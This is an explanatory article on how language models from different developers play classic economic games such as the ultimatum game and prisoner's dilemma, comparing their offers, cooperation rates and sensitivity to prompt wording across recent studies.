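# Uniform strategic play across different language models in classic economic games

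## The four games and how a language model plays them

Language models are programs that produce text, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now offer them as agents that shop, bargain and bid for their users. When two such agents meet, each one's outcome depends partly on what the other does. Economists have long studied such situations with small laboratory games, and in recent years researchers have run language models through the same games. A practical question behind much of this work is whether an analyst can still treat models from rival companies as independent players if they choose alike. Standard predictions of play assume that players who cannot talk to each other decide independently. That assumption is usually reasonable for two strangers in a laboratory, but it is less obvious for two programs that learned from much the same text.

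Most of the evidence comes from the ultimatum game, the dictator game, the beauty contest and the prisoner's dilemma. Each game has a textbook prediction for selfish, fully rational players and decades of results from human players.

### Dividing a sum of money

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if the responder rejects, both receive nothing. For example, if the proposer offers 40 out of 100 dollars and the responder accepts, the proposer receives 60 dollars and the responder receives 40.

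Suppose both players care only about their own money. Backward induction solves the game from its last move to its first. The responder moves last and would accept one dollar, since the alternative is nothing. The proposer foresees this and offers one dollar.

That outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. There are others. Suppose the responder plans to reject anything below 40 and the proposer offers exactly 40. This is a Nash equilibrium because the proposer would lose everything by offering less, and the responder, who already gets 40, gains nothing from a different plan. Backward induction rules it out because a selfish responder would not carry out the threat, since rejecting an offer of 20, for example, would cost it 20 dollars.

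People do carry out such threats. In the first ultimatum game experiment, from 1982, one responder refused 1.20 marks out of 4. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offer 40.4 percent of the sum on average and that responders reject 16.2 percent of offers. Mean offers vary considerably between studies. One study in Peru, with 21 participants, found a mean of 26 percent, and one in Japan, with 11, found 51 percent. The offered share falls by less than six percentage points between the smallest and the largest stakes in the data, measured against national income per head.

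An offer of 40 percent in the ultimatum game can come from a taste for fairness or from fear of rejection, and the game alone cannot separate the two. The dictator game removes the fear, because one player divides the 100 dollars and the other has no say. A selfish player keeps all of it. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) summarised more than a hundred experiments. In these experiments, 64 percent of dictators gave something, and the average share given was 28.3 percent. The gap between 28 and 40 percent gives a rough idea of how much of an ultimatum offer is meant to avoid rejection. It is only rough because different people played the two games under different procedures. Some dictator experiments, for instance, have every subject decide as a dictator and then pay out only half of the decisions.

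### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In the two-thirds beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. If five players pick 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, the average is 40, two-thirds of it is 26.7, and the player who picked 30 wins.

The textbook solution discards bad guesses in steps. The average cannot exceed 100, so the winning target cannot exceed 66.7, and nobody has a reason to guess higher than that. If every player sees this, the target cannot exceed 44.4; if every player also knows that the others see it, the ceiling drops to 29.6. After n steps it stands at 100 × (2/3)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, and everyone guessing zero is the Nash equilibrium. (Where the rules allow only whole numbers, everyone guessing 1 is an equilibrium as well, provided the group is large enough.)

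Human subjects typically start with a guess of about 37, well above zero. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), a study of 25 models from seven developers across 38 games, takes this figure from Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments. If the average is 37, the winning target is 24.7, so 37 is a poor guess even against other people, and zero would probably lose too. To win, a player must estimate how far the others will reason, so economists use the game to measure depth of reasoning. They usually do this with a level-k model, in which each player reasons one step beyond the opponents they imagine.

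A beauty contest between two models is a different test from one among many. With two players, the lower guess always wins, so a guess of zero cannot lose, and a player who notices this doesn't need to think about the opponent.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect. The usual payoffs, in points, are these:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
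|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 each | 0 for the player, 5 for the other |
| **Player defects** | 5 for the player, 0 for the other | 1 each |

Defecting earns more points than cooperating whatever the other player does. It earns 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. If the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperation earns 3q points on average and defection earns 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Defecting therefore earns 1 + q more points, which is positive for every q. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, though it gives each player 1 point and mutual cooperation would give each 3.

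A player can also use a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with set probabilities, such as cooperating with probability 0.4 and defecting with probability 0.6. If two players both do this independently, each earns 2.04 points on average. Either could raise its average to 2.6 by always defecting, so the pair is not in equilibrium, and the same is true of any mixture that includes some cooperation. In other games, the equilibrium does require chance. The simplest is matching pennies, in which each player shows one side of a coin, and one player wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. The opponent can exploit any lean towards heads or tails, so in equilibrium both players show each side half the time.

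Affonso reports that people cooperate about 37 percent of the time when they play once and never meet again, citing Mengel (2018), *Risk and Temptation*, a meta-study of 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. The figure averages over games with quite different payoffs, which affect how often people cooperate. Mengel found that the risk of cooperating alone, which depends on how much a player loses by cooperating against a defector, best explained the variation across one-shot games. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalyzed only the games in the same data where the payoffs have the proper order and mutual cooperation gives the highest joint total. In that smaller set, the effect of risk was no longer significant. In their own experiments, with 1,993 participants, people cooperated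 more when mutual cooperation paid much more than mutual defection. The payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0 meet both of their conditions (two cooperators earn 6 points together, a defector and a cooperator only 5), but the 37 percent average is not a forecast for this particular table.

The 37 percent is also a share of choices across many people rather than the probability that any one of them makes that choice. In the usual experiment, each subject picks one action, and the experimenter never learns whether the same person would have chosen differently on another day. Heuer and Orland (2019), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared subjects who had to pick a single action with subjects who could choose a mixed strategy, hypothesizing that people who can mix will match their cooperation more closely to what they expect of others. An experimenter can ask a language model the same question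 many times and see how often its choice changes.

Many experiments repeat the dilemma a known number of times with the same partner. Over ten rounds, steady mutual cooperation earns each player 30 points, while steady mutual defection earns 10. Backward induction still predicts defection in every round. Both players defect in round ten because no later round depends on it. Since round ten is then settled whatever happens in round nine, they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Human subjects do cooperate, though less as the end approaches, and Affonso gives a last-round cooperation rate of 10 to 20 percent from earlier laboratory work. That range, rather than the 37 percent from one-shot play, is the right benchmark for a model's behaviour in a final round.

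### One trial with a model

The experimenter sends the model a text prompt and reads its choice from the reply. In Affonso's experiments, the prompt contains the rules, the history of play and a request for a choice. In round seven of a ten-round dilemma, for example, the model receives the payoffs in words (both choose J, 3 points each; both choose F, 1 point each; and so on), the total number of rounds, a record of what both players chose and earned in the first six, and a question about which option it chooses now. The history has to be included every time because the model retains nothing between requests in this set-up.

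Each trial labels the options with a pair of neutral letters, such as J and F or Q and X, instead of "cooperate" and "defect". The order of the options also changes at random between rounds. Otherwise, a high cooperation rate might reflect only a preference for a pleasant word or for the first item in a list.

Affonso also uses no system prompt, the standing instruction that tells a model how to behave throughout a conversation. This matters for measuring a model's disposition, meaning how it tends to choose when its instructions don't tell it how to play, because instructions can change its choices. In an early study, *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, Guo (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 play five-round ultimatum games and told it to pretend to be a human player who maximises payoffs, thinks strategically and is either selfish or concerned with fairness. Proposers told to be selfish offered around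 30 dollars out of 100, and those told to be fair offered around 40. The model was the same, so the difference of about ten dollars came from the prompt.

Another setting is the sampling temperature, which controls how the program draws from the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next piece of text. Suppose the model gives J a probability of 0.7 and F a probability of 0.3. At temperature 1 the program uses these probabilities unchanged, so about seven runs in ten produce J. At temperature 0.5 it squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises J to about 0.84, and at temperature 0 it picks J every time. If the model writes out some reasoning before it answers, sampling also affects the reasoning, and the calculation is no longer this simple. Affonso and Guo both used temperature 1. At that setting a model can appear to play a mixed strategy, even in a game such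 as the one-shot dilemma, where mixing serves no purpose.

A model's answers vary between runs, so a single run is weak evidence of how it usually plays. If a model cooperates half the time in a one-shot game, its observed cooperation rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points over 100 runs and 22 over five runs. Guo ran each condition 100 times. Affonso ran five trials per pairing for 16 of the 25 models and one trial per pairing for the other nine, which include the most capable ones. The ten choices in a ten-round trial are not independent, since an early defection can affect all the later choices.

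A model can play against a copy of itself (self-play), a different model (cross-play), or a fixed program, such as one that always defects or one that plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move. The opponent affects the result, so a model that answers defection with defection will look cooperative against a copy of itself and hostile against a program that always defects. Affonso's 16 models played one another and themselves, but the nine others played only fixed programs. His data therefore contain no games between, say, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which is the kind of game that the question about rival companies concerns.

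Guo examined the reasoning that GPT-4 generated before its choices and found that some players cooperated on the assumption that their own defection could provoke the other player to defect in the same round. Guo calls this an error of judgment, and it is one between strangers who choose simultaneously. Between two copies of one model, the assumption is still wrong about cause and effect, but the two choices may well tend to match.

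The largest difference from a human experiment is that the model keeps no money. Guo's 100 dollars and Affonso's points exist only in the prompt, so a model that rejects a 20-dollar offer gives up nothing, unlike a person playing for real money. Oosterbeek and colleagues excluded studies without real money from their meta-analysis, which would rule out trials with language models. Comparing a model's offers with the human average of 40 percent therefore compares hypothetical choices with paid ones. The samples also differ, because a hundred human subjects have different histories, while a hundred runs of one model all come from the same source. The model has also very likely met these games in its training text, where the payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0 are standard. Replacing the names of the actions with neutral letters doesn't hide those numbers.

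A model is a doubtful stand-in for human subjects because it has no money at stake. This matters less when the results are used to predict how AI agents will behave, since an agent that bargains for a customer does not keep the money either. Affonso notes that his experiments did not test whether choices made over points in a short prompt carry over to a long negotiation over someone's actual funds.

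## What it means for models to play alike

"Playing alike" can mean at least four things. Two models may make the same choice on average, have the same distribution of choices, follow the same response rule, or change their choices together from one situation to the next. They can match on one of these and differ on the others.

| Claim | What the models share | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Same average | The mean offer, guess or cooperation rate | Coefficient of variation |
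| Same distribution | How often each possible choice occurs | Wasserstein distance |
| Same response rule | How the choice depends on payoffs, history and opponent | Conditional choice rates |
| Choices that vary together | Which situations raise or lower the choice | Covariance, agreement rate |

### Averages, distributions and response rules

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the models' averages divided by their mean. If three models offer 40, 45 and 50 dollars out of 100 on average, the standard deviation is 4.1 and the coefficient is 4.1/45, or 0.09. A coefficient of zero means all the averages are equal.

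Models can behave quite differently even when their average choices are the same. If one model always offers 50 dollars and another offers 40 half the time and 60 the other half, both average 50 but they never make the same offer. The Wasserstein distance between them is 10 dollars, because the first model's offers would have to move by that much on average to match the second model's distribution. *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used this distance to compare chatbots from five developers in six games, with 50 independent responses per game. The chatbots' answers were much more concentrated than those of human players, but different chatbots concentrated on different choices.

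In a game with two actions, the Wasserstein distance between two models' choices is the difference between their cooperation rates. Two models that cooperate at the same rate on a single move of a prisoner's dilemma therefore have the same distribution of choices.

A response rule maps what a player sees to its choice, or to the probabilities of its choices. Researchers usually measure a small part of it with conditional choice rates, such as how often a model cooperates after the other player has cooperated and how often after a defection. In Affonso's games, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated 38.5 percent of the time and Ministral 14B, a small model from the developer Mistral, 37.5 percent. GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated 63 percent of the time after cooperation and 6 percent after defection, compared with 48 and 24 percent for Ministral. GPT-4.1 Mini's cooperation rate also varied more across trials,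 with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, compared with 19 for Ministral. Although the two models have similar average cooperation rates, Ministral would probably lose more against an opponent that always defects, because it cooperates more often after a defection.

The same problem arises when researchers compare models with people. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent when their partners changed. Telling the models whether their partners would change wasn't enough to reproduce this drop. A model could therefore match one of the human averages and still respond to partners differently than people do.

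Two models with exactly the same response rule would also match on the other measures if they faced the same situations. No experiment can fully establish that two models share a response rule, because it covers only the situations the researcher thought to include.

### Agreement over ten wordings

The agreement rate is the probability that two players, asked separately, choose the same action. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, calculate it as the sum over actions of the product of the two players' probabilities. If one player cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q, the agreement rate is

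pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Two models with identical distributions agree 82 percent of the time if both cooperate with probability 0.9, but only 50 percent of the time if both cooperate with probability 0.5. If either model cooperates with probability 0.5, the agreement rate is 50 percent whatever the other does. A low agreement rate can therefore mean that both models are unpredictable rather than that they differ. It helps to compare the rate with each model's self-agreement rate, which is how often it agrees with a separate copy of itself.

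Comparing each run with itself inflates a model's self-agreement rate, especially in small samples. If a model cooperates in three of five runs and defects in two, 40 percent of the pairs of different runs match, but including self-comparisons raises the figure to 52 percent. Ballestero and colleagues leave self-comparisons out, though including them would make little difference with 50 responses per question. They use "primary" monoculture to mean likeness when models have no incentive to match, and "strategic" monoculture to mean likeness that models adjust in response to incentives.

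Now suppose a researcher writes one prisoner's dilemma in ten different wordings and gives all ten to two models. Both models cooperate half the time overall. This is compatible with at least three situations:

- Both models choose at random on every wording, with even odds. They agree 50 percent of the time.
- The wording settles each model's choice, and the same five wordings make both models cooperate. They agree on all ten.
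- The wording settles each model's choice, but the five wordings that make one model cooperate make the other defect. They agree on none.

The models can also overlap in part. If they share three of their five cooperative wordings, for example, they agree on six of the ten. The averages are the same in every case, so an analyst cannot tell from them which case holds.

Covariance can. Let p and q now stand for each model's cooperation probability on a given wording, and p̄ and q̄ for their averages over all the wordings. The average of the product pq equals p̄q̄ plus the covariance of p and q, and the same covariance appears again in the product of the defection probabilities. So the average agreement rate is

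p̄q̄ + (1 − p̄)(1 − q̄) + 2 Cov(p, q).

The part of the agreement rate without the covariance is 0.5 in all three situations. The covariance is 0 when both models randomise, which gives an agreement rate of 50 percent. It is 0.25 when the same wordings move them in the same direction, which gives 100 percent, and −0.25 when the wordings move them in opposite directions, which gives 0 percent.

To estimate the covariance, a researcher has to run each wording several times and keep the results separate. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) did this with high-stakes advice rather than games. It described the same probabilities as gains or as losses and generated three answers to each prompt. The answers differed much more between the two framings than between repeated runs of the same prompt, so chance variation could not explain the difference.

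### How much wording matters in practice

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, ran an experiment close to the example. Two copies of a model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, 30 times per version. The prompt told both copies to maximise their long-term payoff and look for patterns in the opponent's behaviour that they could exploit. The researchers wrote this instruction as plain prose, as a bullet list or as a table, with nearly the same words each time. The cooperation rate changed as follows, in percentage points:

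| Model | From prose to bullet list | From prose to table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75 | −1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −78 | −14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −36 | −36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1 | −8 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded in largely the same way. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to both changes equally, and DeepSeek V3.2 hardly responded to either. Describing the game in moral terms raised cooperation by 19 points for GPT-5.2 but had no significant effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. So whether two of these models look alike depends on which two are compared and what is varied.

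I would not read the 75 points as the effect of a bullet list on a single decision, though.

 

The same change moved GPT-5.2 by an average of 27 points against four fixed programs. The effect is larger in self-play, probably because an early defection by one copy leads the other to defect as well. The instruction also tells the models how to play, so the experiment measures their responses to an instruction rather than their dispositions. Ye and colleagues record an answer as a defection if the software cannot read it after one retry, so a format that produced unreadable answers would appear to increase defection.

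In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their own earlier results after finding that a length limit had left some models' answers empty and that the software had filled the gaps with fixed actions. They also fixed a separate error in their analysis of wording, and this fix reversed the original finding. In the corrected results, from a game in which players can bluff about a hidden number, Claude Haiku bluffs about 59 percent of the time under every wording. GPT-4o-mini bluffs 8 percent of the time under the original wording and 65 to 67 percent under the others. The two models would therefore look very different in a study that used only the original wording, but similar in one that used only the others.

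Some changes of wording make almost no difference. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) replaced "Now make your decision" with "Please make your decision now" and found no credible effect on cooperative play. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tried three paraphrases of its prompts on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and the results moved by about two percentage points. By contrast, *Framing the Game* (2025) varied the story around the prisoner's dilemma and found large and mostly predictable changes in the models' choices. The bullet list shows that a paraphrase can also matter, even when the context stays the same.

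Covariance also has to be compared with a baseline, because two models that both cooperate more when the payoff for cooperating is higher will have a positive covariance across games, as will many pairs of people. The same problem arises with exam questions, where two models may give the same wrong answer because it is tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses the other models' answers to estimate the agreement expected by chance on each question.

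There is good evidence from outside games that models vary together. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on one dataset, compared with 13 percent expected from random choice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, while correlations between human forecasters' errors are typically 0.1 to 0.3. Neither study involved an opponent, so the results make shared variation in games more plausible but do not show that it occurs.

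### Why copies can match without influencing each other

Separate calls to the same model with the same prompt are independent draws, because each call uses its own random numbers and neither prompt contains the other call's answer. If a model cooperates with probability 0.7 on a certain prompt, two copies both cooperate 49 percent of the time and both defect 9 percent of the time, so they agree 58 percent of the time. They agree this often only because they have the same probabilities. Someone who already knows the probability is 0.7 learns nothing about the second copy's choice from seeing the first's.

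Two models' choices can be dependent because both models receive the same input. Suppose a trading platform picks one of the ten wordings at random and sends it to two copies of a model whose choice depends only on the wording. Each copy cooperates half the time, and the two always match. Someone who knows the wording can predict each copy's choice without knowing the other's, but to someone who doesn't, the choices look random and perfectly correlated.

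Correlation between copies' choices can also come from an observer's ignorance of their shared disposition. Suppose an analyst thinks a model is equally likely to have a cooperation probability of 0.9 or 0.1. Before any play, the analyst expects each copy to cooperate with probability 0.5. If the first copy cooperates, the probability that the model is the cooperative kind rises to 0.9, and the analyst should now expect the second copy to cooperate with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. For the analyst, the probability that both copies cooperate is therefore 0.41, rather than the 0.25 that two independent coin flips would give, even though neither copy has affected the other. If the analyst had tested the model thoroughly beforehand, the first copy's choice would not change the prediction for the second.

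### The contrast between coordination and cooperation

Affonso's April 2026 study makes the broadest claim about which kinds of play models share. Its 25 models played 38 games in eight categories: cooperation, coordination, fairness, strategic depth, trust, competition, negotiation and risk. The 16 models in the cross-play, most of them small and cheap, played one another in every game.

The main result is that models are similar in coordination and strategic depth, with coefficients of variation of 0.06 and 0.11, but very different in cooperation, where the highest rate is 48 times the lowest. Because this compares coefficients of variation with a ratio, the table below gives the same statistics for each category. The differences, the ratios and the coefficient for cooperation are calculated from Affonso's published values.

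| Index | Lowest to highest | Difference | Ratio | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 0.62 to 0.85 | 0.23 | 1.4 | 0.06 |
| Strategic depth | 0.54 to 0.90 | 0.36 | 1.7 | 0.11 |
| Cooperation | 0.015 to 0.715 | 0.70 | 48 | 0.51 |

The contrast between cooperation and strategic depth remains when both are put on a common measure, but it is much smaller than a reader would expect from the figure of 48. The coefficient for cooperation is nearly five times the one for strategic depth, and the difference between the highest and lowest models is about twice as large for cooperation.

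The ratio is so high because the lowest cooperation rate, that of GPT-5 Nano, is only 1.5 percent. Without this model, the ratio falls from 48 to 11, while the difference falls only from 70 to 65 percentage points. The ratio also depends on which action one counts. The same two extreme models defected 28.5 and 98.5 percent of the time, a ratio of 3.5. Affonso warns that a company moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but his table implies defection rates of 49.7 and 93.7 percent, which is less than twice as often. The coefficient of variation is less sensitive to this choice, but it still drops from 0.51 to 0.33 if one counts defections.

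The indices also measure different things, so a spread of 0.1 on one need not mean the same as a spread of 0.1 on another. A cooperation rate counts one model's own choices, while the coordination rate counts rounds in which both players' choices match. Against an opponent that picks between two options at random, every model matches half the time whatever it does, which pulls the models' scores together. The coordination category even includes matching pennies, where equilibrium play produces a rate of one half. The strategic depth score draws on beauty contests and several other games whose raw results are guesses, requests and stopping points.

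Affonso also compared the models' full distributions of choices using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how much two distributions differ but ignores how far apart the choices are. The models again differed more in cooperative games than in competitive ones, which supports the finding without relying on the indices. But he added one to every count before the calculation, which can make distributions look more alike in games with many possible choices, such as auctions.

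The models also faced different opponents, which complicates the comparison. In the rounds used to calculate the conditional cooperation rates, the opponent had cooperated in the previous round 72 percent of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, the most cooperative model, and 31 percent of the time for GPT-5 Nano. The models partly caused this difference themselves, because opponents such as tit-for-tat return cooperation, but the design also contributed, because Claude Opus 4.6 met only fixed programs while GPT-5 Nano also met other models. If both had met cooperation half the time and kept the same conditional rates, Claude Opus 4.6 would have cooperated about 49 percent of the time and GPT-5 Nano about 2 percent. The gap would shrink from 70 points to 47, which is still large. Among the 16 models in the cross-play, the rates range from 1.5 to 56.8 percent.

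The averages for the nine frontier models are less precise because each pairing had only one trial. Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation rate is based on 72 trials and has a 95 percent confidence interval of 64 to 79 percent, while GPT-5 Nano's is based on 378 trials and has an interval of 1.0 to 1.9 percent. Sampling error cannot explain the gap between these two models, but it could easily explain the order of the four most cooperative models, whose averages lie within 2.5 points of one another.

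The paper's trial counts do not add up either. It gives 54,560 trials for the cross-play part and about 3,300 for the frontier models, but only 51,906 in total. The counts listed for each model sum to 47,969 for cross-play and 3,937 for the frontier models, which matches the total, so 54,560 may be the number of trials planned rather than completed. The supplement states that the analysis of final rounds uses 7 to 20 games per model, which would make at most 500 games for 25 models, but it gives a total of 7,668. The table of cooperation rates lists between 56 and 616 trials per model and sums to 7,668, so the range of 7 to 20 is probably wrong. If some 6,600 planned cross-play trials are missing, the averages for the 16 models may be based on unequal sets of opponents, which matters most for models whose choices depend heavily on what the other player does.

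## Fair offers in the ultimatum and dictator games

Early experiments suggested that language models share a norm of fairness. In Guo's ultimatum games, GPT-4 made offers roughly similar to people's. Mei and colleagues (2024) compared several versions of ChatGPT with human players in economic games. All these models came from OpenAI, so the results could not show whether another company's model would make the same offers.

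Later in 2024, Xie and colleagues tested five families of chatbots on the same games. Most of the flagship models gave exactly $50 out of $100, both as dictators and as proposers in the ultimatum game. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the main exception. It often split the money evenly as a dictator, but as a proposer it offered $90 to $99 in many runs. Across all six games, the Llama 3.1, Claude and Mistral Large models made fairly similar choices.

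In studies from 2026, chatbots' average offers range from almost nothing to two-thirds of the money. These studies cover more models than earlier ones and vary the sums, the opponents and the instructions. Before them, it was reasonable to think that most chatbots split money evenly.

### Average offers in the 2026 studies

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models to divide $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The prompt either gave the money to the model or asked it to advise a user, and the other player was either a person or another AI. This made 16 situations, each run 50 or 100 times. The prompts gave the models no persona. In separate runs, the models took the responder's role and named the lowest share they would accept.

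| Model | Mean offer (%) | Mean lowest acceptable share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33.1 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 36.3 |

GPT-5 mini comes close to the selfish benchmark in both roles, while Mistral 7B and the small Llama model offer well over half. The large Llama model's average offer of 44 percent is the closest to the 40 percent that people offer, but it combines two very different kinds of offer. The model gave away about 92 percent of $10 when it played for itself against another AI, and recommended giving about 20 percent when it advised a user.

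In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten models as proposers and as dictators, with 150 queries per condition. The stakes ranged from 20 to 200,000 rupees, or about $0.24 to $2,400. The instructions came from an experiment in Indian villages by Andersen and colleagues (2011). They encourage low offers with the argument that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, so the lowest offer leaves the proposer with the most. People given these instructions offered only 19 percent on average, about half the usual figure.

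The models' average offers ranged from 2 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 45 percent for GPT-5.1. Two of the model names are uncertain, because the paper's text refers to GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 but its appendix lists the identifiers of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) is the newest of the three studies. It tested twelve models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results may not carry over to large commercial models. Each model played both roles in ultimatum games over 100 points, and most played 300 games. On average, seven of the twelve offered within three points of an even split, three offered 20 to 22 points, one offered 40 and one offered 60. The average over all twelve was 42.5, close to the human figure, but only the model that offered 40 passed the statistical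 test for equivalence with people.

The coefficients of variation in this table are calculated from the published averages:

| Study | Models | Lowest to highest mean offer | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Araujo and Uhlig | 6 | 7.5 to 67.9% | 0.53 |
| Polachek and colleagues | 10 | 2 to 45% | 0.64 |
| Bin Tareaf | 12 | 20 to 60% | 0.30 |

Affonso's coefficient for cooperation, where models differed widely, was 0.51, and ultimatum offers in two of the three studies varied at least that much. Affonso reports that Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent in ultimatum games and that OpenAI's newest models offered less. The models in all these experiments date from spring 2026 or earlier.

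Some of the variation comes from the experiments rather than the models. Gemini 1.5 Pro offered nearly everything in many of Xie and colleagues' runs and nearly nothing in Polachek and colleagues' experiment. The model versions may have differed slightly, but the advice to offer the minimum is a more likely cause. The model may also sometimes have reported the amount it would keep instead of the amount it offered, since a selfish proposer who made that mistake would answer 90 to 99. Araujo and Uhlig guarded against this by requiring both amounts in every answer and discarding answers where the two did not add up to the total.

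### Fairness or fear of rejection

Polachek and colleagues wanted to see how much of an offer is made to avoid rejection, so they ran both games with nearly the same instructions. The averages below are in percent and weight their five stakes equally.

| Model | Offer in the ultimatum game | Gift as dictator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37 | 22 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25 | 15 |
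| Opus 4.1 | 19 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 46 |
| GPT-4 | 22 | 49 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 5 | 35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 | 7 |

The first five models offered more when the other player could refuse. GPT-5.1 offered 11 percentage points more, about the same as the gap between the human averages. Opus 4.1 gave almost nothing as a dictator, so nearly all of its ultimatum offer seems to be protection against rejection. Two models can also make similar ultimatum offers for quite different reasons. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 offered 25 and 22 percent in the ultimatum game, but gave 15 and 49 percent as dictators.

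The other five models gave more as dictators than they offered as proposers, which fear of rejection cannot explain. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models fail to see the strategic difference between the games. But the difference could also come from the prompts. Both versions recommend giving the minimum, but the ultimatum version also argues at some length that a responder should accept it, so a model that tends to follow advice in its prompt could give less in that game. The results fit both explanations. Both prompts also open by telling the model to respond as if it were human, so strictly speaking the figures measure how models react to instructions rather than their dispositions.

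DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the paper prints two examples for a stake of 20 rupees. In both, the model writes that human proposers offer 30 to 40 percent or more and that people often reject offers below 20 percent. It then goes back and forth between this and the advice to offer 1 rupee, and finally offers 5. However, its most common offer across all runs was 1 rupee.

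Araujo and Uhlig describe offers above half as an "altruistic mode", but the models' explanations often present rejection as the main danger and recommend a generous split to avoid it. Mistral 7B told a user to keep $1 out of $10 and give the other $9 to an AI opponent, to be sure of getting something. This is bad advice for someone who wants money, because even Mistral 7B as a responder asks for no more than about half. Araujo and Uhlig caution that a model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer. They did not run a dictator game, which would have shown how much of the generosity remains when the other player cannot refuse.

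Gemini 1.5 Pro played both games in Xie and colleagues' experiment. If generosity alone explained its ultimatum game offers of 90 to 99 dollars, it should have given about as much in the dictator game, but it often gave only half. The difference is probably due to either an attempt to avoid rejection or a misreading of the question.

### Rejection thresholds

The responder's threshold is the lowest offer it accepts. In Araujo and Uhlig's results, models that offer more also tend to have higher thresholds. The correlation between the two is 0.89, though with only six models. This could mean that each model applies the same standard of fairness in both roles. The large Llama model doesn't fit the pattern, since it offers 44 percent on average but accepts offers as low as 10 percent.

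A model whose averages are consistent can still contradict itself in a particular situation. When DeepSeek-R1 32B advised a user who faced an AI, it recommended offering about 10 percent at every stake. As an AI responder facing a person, the same model would have rejected that offer, because its minimum was about 28 percent at a stake of $10 and more than 10 percent even at the largest stake.

These thresholds are stated minimums, and a model might decide differently about an actual offer. Bin Tareaf therefore gave each model a fixed series of offers between 10 and 50 points out of 100 and recorded which ones it rejected. He then repeated the series, changing only what the responder received for rejecting an offer, from nothing to 40 points.

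The change separates a calculated threshold from a remembered one. A responder who cares only about points should accept everything in the standard game, but should refuse any offer below 40 once rejection pays 40. A responder that merely reproduces the human habit of refusing less than about a third would still accept offers of 33 and 37. The models reacted in very different ways:

- The one model with reasoning training, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, rejected offers up to 37 in more than 95 percent of games and accepted 40 and above.
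- Qwen3-14B raised its threshold from 25 to 33 and Qwen2.5-7B from 33 to 40, which Bin Tareaf counts as moving only part of the way.
- Mistral 7B lowered its threshold from 50 to 45, and Qwen2.5-14B from 33 to 10, although rejection had become more attractive.
- Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the standard game. When rejection paid 40, it refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which fits a remembered human threshold.
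- Qwen3-8B accepted everything in both versions, even 10 points when it could have had 40.

Two other models, Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, rejected almost every offer in the standard game, including an even split. A high rejection rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a model applies a strict standard of fairness or rejects offers regardless of their size.

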